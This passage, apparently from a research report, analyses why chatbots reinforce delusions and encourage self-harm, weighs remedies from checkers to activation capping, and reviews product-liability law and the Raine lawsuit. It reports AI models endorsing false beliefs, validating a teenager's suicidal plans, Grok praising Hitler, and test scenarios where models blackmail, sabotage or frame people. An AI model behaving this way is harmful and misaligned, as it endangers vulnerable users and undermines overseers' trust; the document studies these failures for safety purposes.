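### Which side kept the delusions going?

Mehta and colleagues analyzed the same logs. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades over time. They estimated the effect's strength and duration separately for each direction of influence, and found that the chatbot's own earlier replies were the strongest influence.

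A user's delusional message strongly affected the chatbot, but the effect halved in less than half a reply. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker and halved in about 0.8 of a message. Its effect on its own later replies took 2.5 replies to halve. These effects accumulated because the chatbot endorsed delusions so often. In about a quarter of the chatbot's messages, its earlier replies multiplied the odds of another delusional message by at least 7.4. Users' earlier messages had that much influence on only 2.8% of their own later messages.

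This supports drift, the idea that a chatbot which has given in tends to keep giving in. But a constant disposition could produce a similar pattern. If a user spends 200 messages discussing a perpetual motion machine with a chatbot that always endorses such machines, there will be a long run of endorsements even if no reply affects the next. The statistical model allows for differences between people, but not between the topics that one person discusses. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured factors of this kind could mislead them.

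### Failures that users don't report

Donated logs come from people who noticed that something had gone wrong. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) estimated how often users give no sign of noticing. They used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users shared in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. They removed adversarial, explicit and unusable conversations, which left 168,563 in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled these, and the two researchers each checked 100.

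The chatbot failed to meet the user's goal in 29,640 conversations, or 18%. In 78% of those failures, the user did not complain, correct the chatbot or otherwise show that anything was wrong. This is partly because most of the conversations were a single question and answer, which gave the user no chance to object. In longer conversations, users showed no sign of a problem in 54.7% of failures.

Most of these failures were unhelpful or wrong answers, so the 78% figure doesn't apply to incidents involving self-harm or delusions. But it shows why a company can't estimate its harm rate from complaints. Sycophancy makes the problem worse, because users have no reason to complain when a chatbot supports their false beliefs.

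The most common type of failure in the study is called "the drift", meaning a reply that addresses a different goal from the user's. This can happen in the first answer, and the term does not refer to harm rising over a conversation.

Potts and Sudhof then used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to classify the causes of about a thousand failures. In 79% of them, the chatbot had answered when it should have asked what the user meant. Opus rated 94% of the failures as likely to persist with a more capable chatbot. A habit of answering instead of asking would be a disposition, and it would recur across many topics, as these failures did. But Opus inferred each cause from a single transcript, and nobody replayed the conversations to test the 94% estimate.

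### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

The largest published numbers come from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 how many of its users show signs of crisis in a given week.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts and indirect signs) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
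| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users at the time, this meant about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimates of this kind. At the old rates, the first group would have grown to 630,000 people and each of the others to 1.35 million.

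These estimates count users in distress, not harmful replies, and they don't show whether ChatGPT made anybody worse. Many people are unwell before they open a chatbot, and Platformer notes that nearly a quarter of Americans experience a mental illness each year. Among so many users, some will reach a crisis in a week when they happen to be talking to ChatGPT, even if it answers perfectly.

The estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI says that because such conversations are rare, finding a useful share of them means accepting some false alarms, and that its figures may change significantly as its methods improve. Clinicians who rated replies to users in distress agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

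Estimating the number of incidents from the number of distressed users requires knowing how often replies in these conversations are harmful. OpenAI reported that undesired replies about suicide and self-harm had fallen by an estimated 65%, but did not give the starting rate. If 1 in 1,000 of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal intent received a harmful reply, there would be 1,200 such cases a week, or 12,000 if the rate were 1 in 100. No public incident database has close to either number of cases.

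### How incident databases record causes

Incident databases could in principle show which causes are common. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues combined two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two researchers coded each incident by hand for who was harmed, what the harm was, and which failures led to it.

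Their list has 14 types of failure. Malicious use, such as fraud with faked voices, was by far the most common, contributing to 198 incidents. Hallucination contributed to 56, failure to meet the norms of the context to 36, and failure of safety guardrails to 13. None of the types covers random error, drift or sycophancy. A chatbot that encourages self-harm would probably count as a guardrail failure, however often it did so.

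Other schemes have the same gap. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes six "mechanisms of harm". Three are intentional: harmful design, misuse, and attacks on an AI system. The other three are failures of the AI, failures of human oversight, and harms from how an organisation integrates the system into its work. Chance, drift and disposition would all fall under failures of the AI.

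The AI Incident Database labels its entries in several ways. One set of labels records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, and whether it arose before or after release. Another has separate fields for known and suspected technical failures. The OECD's monitor sorts its entries by characteristics such as industry, type of harm and severity. None of these schemes has a field for random error, drift or disposition.

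Adding such a field would not help much at present, because coders work mainly from news reports, which describe what the chatbot wrote but almost never how often it would write the same thing again.

Both databases that Li and colleagues used also define an incident as a single event, which AIAAIC describes as "sudden". This definition fits a threatening message well, but not a delusion that grows over three months as a chatbot agrees with it. Such a delusion may enter the record only when it ends in a death or an arrest. The coders will then see the final conversation but not the weeks before it, which makes drift especially hard to recognise.

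The counts also do not measure how common each failure is, because journalists prefer striking stories and companies have no duty to send most of their internal findings to these databases. When a report left it unclear whether anyone had suffered harm, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong. They left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. This can cause problems, such as the monitor's entry on the study of warm chatbots, which recorded an experiment as an incident.

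### When a company blames its instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI attributed three incidents in 2025 involving its chatbot, Grok, to changed instructions. In February, users found that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made the change without approval. In May, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. xAI said someone had modified the prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic.

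In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the software around the model, which it said had restored old instructions for 16 hours. Grok was instructed not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. xAI said it had found the responsible lines through experiments, which is essentially the replay method, but it published no harm rates with and without those lines.

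The timing supports xAI's account, because the burst of incidents started and stopped with a change in the product. Random failures would have occurred at a steady rate before and after the update, and drift would have affected long threads on any day.

Instructions explain some chatbot outputs more fully than others. The May instruction concerned the topic that Grok then raised, so almost any obedient model might have done something similar. The July instructions did not mention Hitler, so the model's training or the posts it was answering must have helped turn "be engaging and match the tone" into praise for him. xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying model, but also that the instructions had led Grok to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. The second statement describes a tendency to go along with the context, which the instructions may have strengthened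 or simply stopped suppressing. Running the same instructions and threads on several other models would show how much of the behaviour was particular to Grok.

### What a cluster of similar reports can show

When many people report the same strange behaviour, such as a chatbot that claims to have awakened, it seems unlikely that they were all just unlucky. Whether this inference is sound depends on how the reports came about. For each kind of conversation, the expected number of reports is

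number of replies × harm rate × chance that a harmful reply leads to a report

A cluster can therefore arise because a topic is popular, because replies about it are more often harmful, or because people are more likely to report them. Suppose conversations about AI consciousness make up 1% of replies and 60% of reports. That topic then has about 150 times as many reports per reply as all the others combined. If press coverage makes people ten times as likely to report a harmful reply about it, the harm rate must still be about 15 times as high. That would be good evidence against random failures spread evenly over all conversations. But if coverage made reports 150 times as likely, it would explain the whole difference, and the cluster would not be evidence about the chatbot.

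Even if a cluster remains after this correction, it can't show whether the cause is drift or disposition, because the topics in the reports also tend to produce very long conversations. In the invented example below, a chatbot sends 10,000 replies about users' grand theories, 8,000 of them late in a conversation, and 100,000 replies about other topics, 5,000 of them late.

| | Harm rate if only drift operates | Harm rate if only a disposition operates |
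| --- | --- | --- |
| Grand theories, early replies | 0.1% | 1.62% |
| Grand theories, late replies | 2% | 1.62% |
| Other topics, early replies | 0.1% | 0.195% |
| Other topics, late replies | 2% | 0.195% |
| Harmful replies about grand theories | 162 | 162 |
| Harmful replies about other topics | 195 | 195 |

The two cases produce the same totals for each topic, although topic makes no difference in the first and length makes none in the second. To tell them apart, an analyst needs the number of both harmful and harmless replies at each stage of the conversations. Companies have this information in their logs, but incident databases, support groups and the lawyers who collect transcripts for lawsuits lack it.

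Outsiders can partly make up for this with simulated users. In an evaluation published in August 2026, the research organisation Transluce had 157 simulated users in crisis talk to 77 model versions from at least eight developers. Each version was tested with the same simulated users, so differences in topic, length of use or press coverage can't explain the differences between models. GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models.

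Differences this large are good evidence that the tendency to reinforce delusions is a property of particular models and that developers can reduce it. However, Transluce tested the older models through the developers' programming interfaces, where safeguards may differ from those in the apps people used. The test conversations also averaged only about 20 messages, whereas the longest conversation in the donated logs had 5,067.

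## Which remedy fits which cause?

In Transluce's tests, the newest models reinforced delusions far less often than GPT-4o did, so developers can evidently reduce this kind of harm. The right remedy depends on why the harm rate is high. Making replies less random won't help if the model's most likely reply is harmful, and shortening conversations won't help if the first reply is already harmful.

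### Redrawing and filtering

A company can reduce random failures without retraining the model. It can lower the temperature. It can also generate five replies, use software to group them by the position they take, and send one from the largest group. Or it can check each reply with a second model and regenerate any that fail.

The table shows the harm rate that remains after each remedy. The temperature column assumes that the harm depends on a single choice between two words, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds of harm. The checker catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly rejects 1% of harmless ones.

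| Harm rate before | Temperature halved | Majority of five replies | Checker with redraws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| 60% | 69% | 68% | 13% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 66% |

At a harm rate of 1%, all three remedies cut the harm to a tenth of its original level or less. At 60%, the first two increase it, because they favour whatever the model does most often. *The Hot Mess of AI* similarly found that averaging o4-mini's answers reduced their scatter but left their bias unchanged.

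The checker still helps at a 60% harm rate because its verdict doesn't depend on the chatbot's disposition. It divides the odds of harm by about ten in every row, but the remaining risk can still be high. At 60%, it leaves a harm rate of 13%, so a user who reads 20 replies has a 94% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

A checker that shares the chatbot's leaning can make the problem worse. Suppose 30% of a model's replies agree with a false belief, and a reward model scores each of these above every correction. If the software draws four replies and sends the highest-scoring one, the user will get agreement 76% of the time. With sixteen replies, the figure is 99.7%. This is an extreme version of what Shapira and colleagues measured on prompts where the reward favoured agreement.

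Lowering the temperature does little to reduce drift. In the simulations by Shimgekar and colleagues, delusion-related language rose in much the same way at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1. When Laban and colleagues lowered GPT-4o mini's temperature from 1 to 0, the gap between its good and bad runs shrank from 16 points to 7 if the model received the whole task at once, but stayed at about 50 points if the task came in pieces. They suggest that one different word in an early reply can change everything after it.

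### Shorter sessions

Microsoft tried to prevent drift by ending conversations before they got long. In February 2023, it limited Bing's chatbot to five questions per session and 50 per day, and cleared the context after each session. The company said the vast majority of users found their answers within five questions and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Many users wanted longer chats, and Microsoft soon raised the limits to six turns per chat and 60 per day, and later to 20 and 200. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* reports that the model had sometimes confused its own answers, search results and the user's questions. Microsoft had since added tags to track who had said what. On 1 June 2023 Microsoft raised the limits to 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*. The tags addressed a cause of the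 trouble and may have made the low limit less necessary. None of these notices includes a harm rate, so they don't show how much the limit itself reduced harm.

The earlier calculation about concessions, in which a chatbot that gives in tends to keep doing so, gives a rough idea of how much limiting session length helps. If a user presses the same harmful request for fifty replies, about 62% of the replies will be unsafe. If every session ends after five replies and the user starts again, the share falls to 27%. With thirty-reply sessions it is still 58%, so the limit has to be very short to work against drift that happens mostly in the first few replies.

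This assumes that each session starts afresh, but stored memory can carry the earlier conversation over, and so can the user. When a chatbot loses track of a conversation, Laban and colleagues advise users to ask it for a summary of everything they have told it and take that to a new conversation. This is good advice for someone writing a program, but if the man who suspects his neighbour follows it, the new conversation might open with the poisoning as an established fact.

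### Recaps and reminders

A company can also repeat important information within the conversation. In the experiments by Laban and colleagues, restating the whole task at the end recovered 52% of GPT-4o's lost performance and 44% of GPT-4o mini's. But in a real conversation, nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Repeating everything the user had said so far in each message recovered only 18% and 31%.

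These gains are in accuracy on tasks such as coding and mathematics. Repeating what a deluded user has said could easily have the opposite effect, because the user's statements are part of the problem. Repeating the company's instructions seems safer. Leins and colleagues reduced drift this way, though a correction that named the model's current mistakes worked far better. Such a correction requires monitoring the conversation for mistakes.

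### Monitoring whole conversations

Shimgekar and colleagues tested a form of monitoring that needs no retraining. They gave each chatbot a classifier's score for the delusional language in the user's latest message. The score reversed the upward trend in delusional language in conversations of 20 and 50 turns. Two people read 100 conversations and judged whether the delusional language was decreasing. In 88 of them, their judgements matched whether the chatbot had received the score.

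The same classifier would be a poor basis for drastic action. It caught 88% of the delusion-related posts in a test set, and its published accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged between 2% and 6% of the others. If 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, only one flag in 230 to 640 would be correct. A false alarm does little harm if it leads to a slightly more careful reply, but it matters a great deal if the company ends the conversation or calls the police.

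Looking at the whole conversation helps because several flags are stronger evidence than one, though not as strong as they would be if the classifier's errors were independent. For example, someone writing a novel about a paranoid narrator will trigger it every day. Monitoring also produces a record of users' apparent mental states, which Shimgekar and colleagues regard as close to health data. They think companies should obtain consent and explain what they infer.

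A company that runs its own model can monitor the model's activations as well as its words. Lu and colleagues suggest using the model's position on the Assistant Axis as a live warning of drift. Monitors of this type may become more common. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems.

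### Holding the model near its usual character

Lu and colleagues also developed a remedy that acts directly on the activations, called activation capping. It prevents the model from moving too far from its usual assistant character. At each word, the software changes a layer's activations *h* as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length one, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it, and *τ* is the lowest position the cap allows. If the position is at or above *τ*, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is three units below *τ*, the minimum is −3, so the software adds three units of *v*, which raises the position to *τ*. Everything else in the activations stays the same.

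To choose *τ*, Lu and colleagues used 912,000 replies in which the models either played a role or answered as themselves. They tried four values and got the best results at the 25th percentile of these replies' positions, which is close to the average position of an ordinary assistant reply. Capping one layer wasn't enough, so they capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, all in the middle or later part of the network.

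Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with instructions to play a harmful character. The capped models did as well as before on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues included the emotional intelligence benchmark because they suspected capping might damage a model's softer skills.

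The result is promising but limited. Without capping, such prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% cut would still leave success rates of roughly 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the layers and *τ* using the same kinds of scores they report, so the method probably looks somewhat better than it would on fresh tests. And the prompts were jailbreaks, in which the model took on the harmful character at once, while the evidence on gradual drift consists of a few replayed conversations.

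Capping can't correct a harmful tendency in the assistant character itself. If a chatbot agrees with a false belief while at its normal position on the axis, capping doesn't change its activations. Capping could also make a chatbot worse at fiction, because requests to write in a particular voice also moved these models away from the assistant end. None of the four benchmarks tests creative writing. Lu and colleagues describe use in commercial products as an open challenge.

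### Changing what training rewards

A disposition to agree calls for changes to training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief:

*r*_corrected(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *λ* · *A*(*x*, *y*)

where *A* is 1 if the reply agrees and 0 if it doesn't. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

*λ* = max{0, (1/*β*) · ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀)}

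where *β* is the strength of optimisation, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of exp(*βr*) over the base model's agreeing and correcting replies.

In the earlier example where agreeing earned one unit more than correcting, the penalty is exactly one unit at any strength, and agreement stays at 30%. In the example where a few corrections had very high scores, the penalty is 0.40 at strength 0.5. It is zero at strength 2, where training already reduced agreement.

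Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of keeping agreement from rising, so in principle the company keeps most of what it wanted from the training. But the penalty only prevents an increase, so a base model that agrees 30% of the time will continue to. The trainers also need to know which prompts contain false beliefs and have software that detects agreement. Agreement is often implied, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

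Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all of them. It prevents agreement from increasing on average, although agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others. They have not trained a model this way, but they cite a 2024 study in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal when choosing the best of several replies. Nobody has yet shown how much of training's other benefits the smallest penalty would preserve.

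Developers can also train a model directly on better answers. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic had Claude search for ways to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including sycophancy. Of the methods Claude proposed for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Claude often obtained cleaner examples by pushing the model's activations away from sycophancy while the model wrote them.

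Across the ten kinds, Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic did not check whether the gains would persist after the extensive further training on other tasks that a commercial model usually goes through.

### Tests that can stop a launch

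After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI committed to testing for sycophancy before releases and to letting problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if its usage figures look good. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sycophantic replies from 5% to 8%, such a test needs about 1,060 replies from each version, preferably to different prompts. It also needs separate results for different kinds of context, because a model can do well on average while agreeing with most of the frightening beliefs in the test.

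A company can ruin such a test by training on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens, using fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can get what it wants by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things 22% of the time. After training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well, the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also included the reasons for the good behaviour, it fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data, to about 1%.

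But training on scenarios that resembled the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in a broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it. A company that trained on its own sycophancy test could pass the test and still release a model that tells deluded users they are right.

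### How far does the training carry over?

Kutasov and colleagues had much more success with examples that looked nothing like the test. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks Claude for advice. Training on them reduced misbehaviour as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios did, with about one twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model did best in the broader audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

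They also trained models on documents about that statement and on stories about admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a similar idea. Training on documents about badly behaved AIs affected a model mainly in situations like those in the documents, and the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the AIs in the documents behaved well or badly.

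The later training may explain part of the disagreement. After training on the documents, Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which pushes in the same direction as the documents, whereas OpenAI used training in reasoning. The models and documents differed too, so this is only a guess.

Results can also vary between models. OpenAI found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios led to broad improvements. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced this with GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results with other open models. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for these models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

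In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two Anthropic publications are compatible, because *Teaching Claude Why* describes some training that generalised very well and some that hardly did. Developers can't yet reliably predict which they will get.

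None of these experiments measured what happens when a frightened user repeats a false belief for sixty turns. A company that has trained a chatbot to stop confirming fears about neighbours should therefore test it on fears about colleagues, doctors and spouses, both early and late in a conversation.

### Withdrawing a model

If a disposition persists, a company can withdraw the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026, and users protested again. Many said they missed its warmth, and some described it as a friend or partner.

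Withdrawing a set of weights stops it from doing further harm, and the company doesn't need to know which part of the training was at fault. The same was true of the April 2025 rollback. The benefit depends on the replacement, and the worst of the newest models in Transluce's tests still reinforced delusions or mania in more than a third of conversations.

A company that withdraws a model can still keep a copy of the weights, so that investigators can replay past incidents on it.

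### Matching remedies to causes

| Cause | Remedies | Sign that they worked | Result if the cause was different |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random failure | Lower temperature, majority of several replies, checker | Rare harmful replies become rarer across many contexts | A strong disposition gets worse with the first two, and drift hardly changes |
| Drift | Short sessions, corrections, monitoring, activation capping | The same message is no more likely to draw a harmful reply after a long conversation than after a short one | A disposition returns at the start of every new session |
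| Disposition | Changed rewards, better training examples, withdrawal | The harm rate falls in contexts that nobody used in training | Scores on single messages may improve while long conversations still go wrong |

The last entry matters because a model can do well on single messages and badly in longer conversations, as Claude Opus 4.1 did in Anthropic's tests.

### What the remedies cost

Users often notice a remedy's drawbacks before its benefits. Microsoft's restrictions on Bing evidently affected harmless questions too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*, the restricted chatbot declined to continue when people asked "How are you?" and refused to answer "What is Bing Chat?"

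Strict remedies can be hardest on the people they are meant to protect. Suppose a filter replaces each reply it rejects with a stock message. With the checker from the first table and a harm rate of 60%, the user would see that message 54% of the time. Harm rates are likely to be that high only in bad contexts, such as a long conversation about suicide, so hardly anyone would see the message in ordinary conversations, but a person in crisis might see it again and again.

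A session limit can also cut a person off during a crisis. If she mentions the pills on her table in her fifth question and the software then clears the context, she has to start again with a chatbot that has no record of them. A company could let such conversations continue, or carry the warning over to the next session and show a crisis line's number. Both options require the software to detect the danger, so a limit alone isn't enough.

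Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them agree more with false beliefs, which suggests that making models less sycophantic could also make them less warm. But a model doesn't have to lose warmth to become less sycophantic. Vennemeyer and colleagues changed a model's false agreement with little effect on its praise. In a conversation that Lu and colleagues replayed, the capped Qwen model still offered emotional support. It is harder to say how much warmth users would accept losing. A lonely person who finds the new model cold may give up chatbots or look for one with fewer safeguards.

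### Acting before the cause is known

People keep using a chatbot while a fault is being investigated. If the fault produces 100 harmful replies a day and finding the cause takes 30 days, a temporary fix that prevents a third of those replies will spare users 1,000 of them. OpenAI began rolling back the GPT-4o update before it could explain the cause, and waiting would have been hard to defend.

Acting early makes sense when a remedy is quick, easy to undo and unlikely to hurt anyone if the diagnosis is wrong. Adding a check on replies about self-harm meets these conditions, and so does returning to a previous version with a better record. Retraining doesn't, because it takes longer and can introduce new faults. Ending conversations with distressed users is quick but may leave someone without help, so a company should have better evidence before doing it.

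Quick action can also destroy evidence. If a company changes the prompt, the filter and the model on the same day and the complaints stop, it won't know which change mattered, and the problem may come back with the next update. To prevent this, the company can first save the weights, instructions and affected conversations. It can then replay the conversations with one change at a time, without exposing users to harm.

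These replays may also help identify the cause. A filter's success is much weaker evidence of the cause, because a filter can block harmful replies whatever produced them.

A makeshift remedy may also make the company less eager to investigate, because fewer people complain. Giving the remedy an expiry date would help, because the company would need to measure the harm rate with and without it to decide whether to extend it.

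## How do the courts treat each kind of failure?

American courts have no category for random failure, drift or disposition. Most private lawsuits over chatbots rely on product liability, which has its own categories of defect. By the time a case reaches a judge, the company has often changed the product, and the court has to decide who pays for past harm.

### Three kinds of defect

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. The standard summary is the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It is not binding until a court adopts it, and the Pennsylvania courts have declined to. But CALI's casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* notes that courts have widely accepted the *Restatement*'s three categories of defect, which seem to match the three descriptions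 of a harmful reply as random error, drift or disposition.

| Defect | When a product has it | Tempting match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturing defect | It departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was | Random failure |
| Design defect | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without it the product is not reasonably safe | Disposition |
| Inadequate warning | Reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and without them the product is not reasonably safe | Drift that the company knew about |

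The usual example of a manufacturing defect is a bottle that leaves the factory with a hairline crack and explodes, while a million others are fine. The injured buyer doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. One harmful chatbot reply in a million looks like the same kind of defect.

The comparison fails because a cracked bottle departs from its maker's design, while a sampled reply comes from the weights, temperature and sampling software that the developer chose, all working as intended. A slot machine designed to pay out once in a thousand pulls isn't malfunctioning when it pays out, and a chatbot with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 is likewise following its design when it produces a harmful reply. The better legal question is whether another design, such as one with a lower temperature or a checker, would have made that reply rarer at a reasonable cost.

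A lawyer could still argue that the harmful reply is a manufacturing defect, because California's test also covers a product that differs from other typical units of the same product line. If every reply counts as a unit, the harmful one differs from the 999 harmless ones. But no two replies are quite alike, and all users get them from the same model, so it seems more natural to treat the chatbot as the product. A manufacturing defect would then be something like a corrupted copy of the weights on one server.

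Courts treat a fault that all units share as a design fault, even if the company didn't intend it. Otherwise every design error would be a manufacturing defect, since companies don't intend their products to injure people. The same rule applies to replies that break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. Such a reply could be seen as a departure from the intended design, because Tech Justice Law (2025), a group that represents many of the people suing OpenAI, describes the Model Spec in one complaint as designed to prevent "the very harms at issue". But the Model Spec states an aim, and if a model misses that aim, every copy misses it in the same way.

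Randomness would be a poor defence even if courts treated a chatbot's random errors as manufacturing defects, because a maker is liable for such defects despite having taken all possible care. A company that persuaded a court to classify a harmful reply this way would make the injured person's case easier.

The other two matches are loose as well. Drift can be a design defect if monitoring or shorter sessions would have prevented it, and a company that knows its chatbot tends to agree with delusions may have to warn users about that too. Warnings suit drift particularly well because users who know that safeguards weaken in long conversations can take precautions, while users who know that one reply in a million is dangerous can't do much. But a warning doesn't excuse a company that could reasonably have made the product safer.

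### Rare harm and the cost of preventing it

Under a design test, courts weigh the risk to all users against the cost and drawbacks of a safer design, so a low harm rate alone doesn't decide the case. Suppose a chatbot sends three billion replies a day, one in a million is harmful, and one in a thousand of those leads to a serious injury, for a total of three serious injuries a day. A checker that stops 90% of harmful replies and costs a hundredth of a cent per reply would cost $300,000 a day and prevent 2.7 injuries, or about $111,000 for each. Many jurors would consider that cheap. But if the checker also rejects 1% of harmless replies, users would lose about 30 million good answers a day, and the company can fairly ask the jury to count that loss.

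In California, an injured person can use either of two tests to show that a product's design was defective. One asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The other weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and once the injured person has shown that the design caused the harm, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater. This helps the injured person considerably when the company holds the model's weights, the logs and the test results.

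### What the Raine family alleges

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best-known of the private suits. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. No court has decided whether their allegations are true.

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it within months. They say the chatbot validated those thoughts, gave him information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign and offered to draft a suicide note.

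The Raines write that Adam's death "was not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" and that the replies "were not random responses" but reflected design choices that kept him talking. They blame GPT-4o's stored memory, human-like manner and sycophancy, and above all a change in OpenAI's rules. Until May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content about self-harm. Under the Model Spec, it was then supposed to give users in distress space to feel heard, and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and put them in a section that called for extra care. The Model Spec also required the chatbot to offer crisis resources and not to encourage self-harm. They call these instructions contradictory.

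This is a claim about a disposition, and a changed document is only indirect evidence of one, because the new rules could affect replies only if OpenAI trained or instructed the model to follow them. Replaying Adam's conversations on versions of the model from before and after each change would show how much the harm rate rose. The Raines point out that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, after the February revision. That is weak evidence about the revision, because by their own account his distress was also growing during those months.

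The Raines also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event. GPT-4o later scored 100% on single-message tests about instructions for self-harm, but 73.5% on tests with several turns. If OpenAI relied mainly on single-message tests before launch, as they infer, its testing was poorly suited to detecting drift. But as with Anthropic's scores, the gap between the two results isn't a clean measure of drift.

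The family's case both relies on drift and plays it down. They cite OpenAI's admission in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and argue that no reasonable consumer would expect this in normal use. But they also call OpenAI's emphasis on long conversations a "distraction" from the change of rules, and say that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. Both could be true, since a bad first reply can get worse later. However, a jury may be more likely to see a deleted rule as a decision than drift, which may sound like a technical limitation.

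The Raines claim strict liability and negligence for both the design and the failure to warn. They don't claim a manufacturing defect, which would contradict their central allegation that ChatGPT was working "exactly as designed".

### What OpenAI answers

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that Adam had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of his chats that needed more context.

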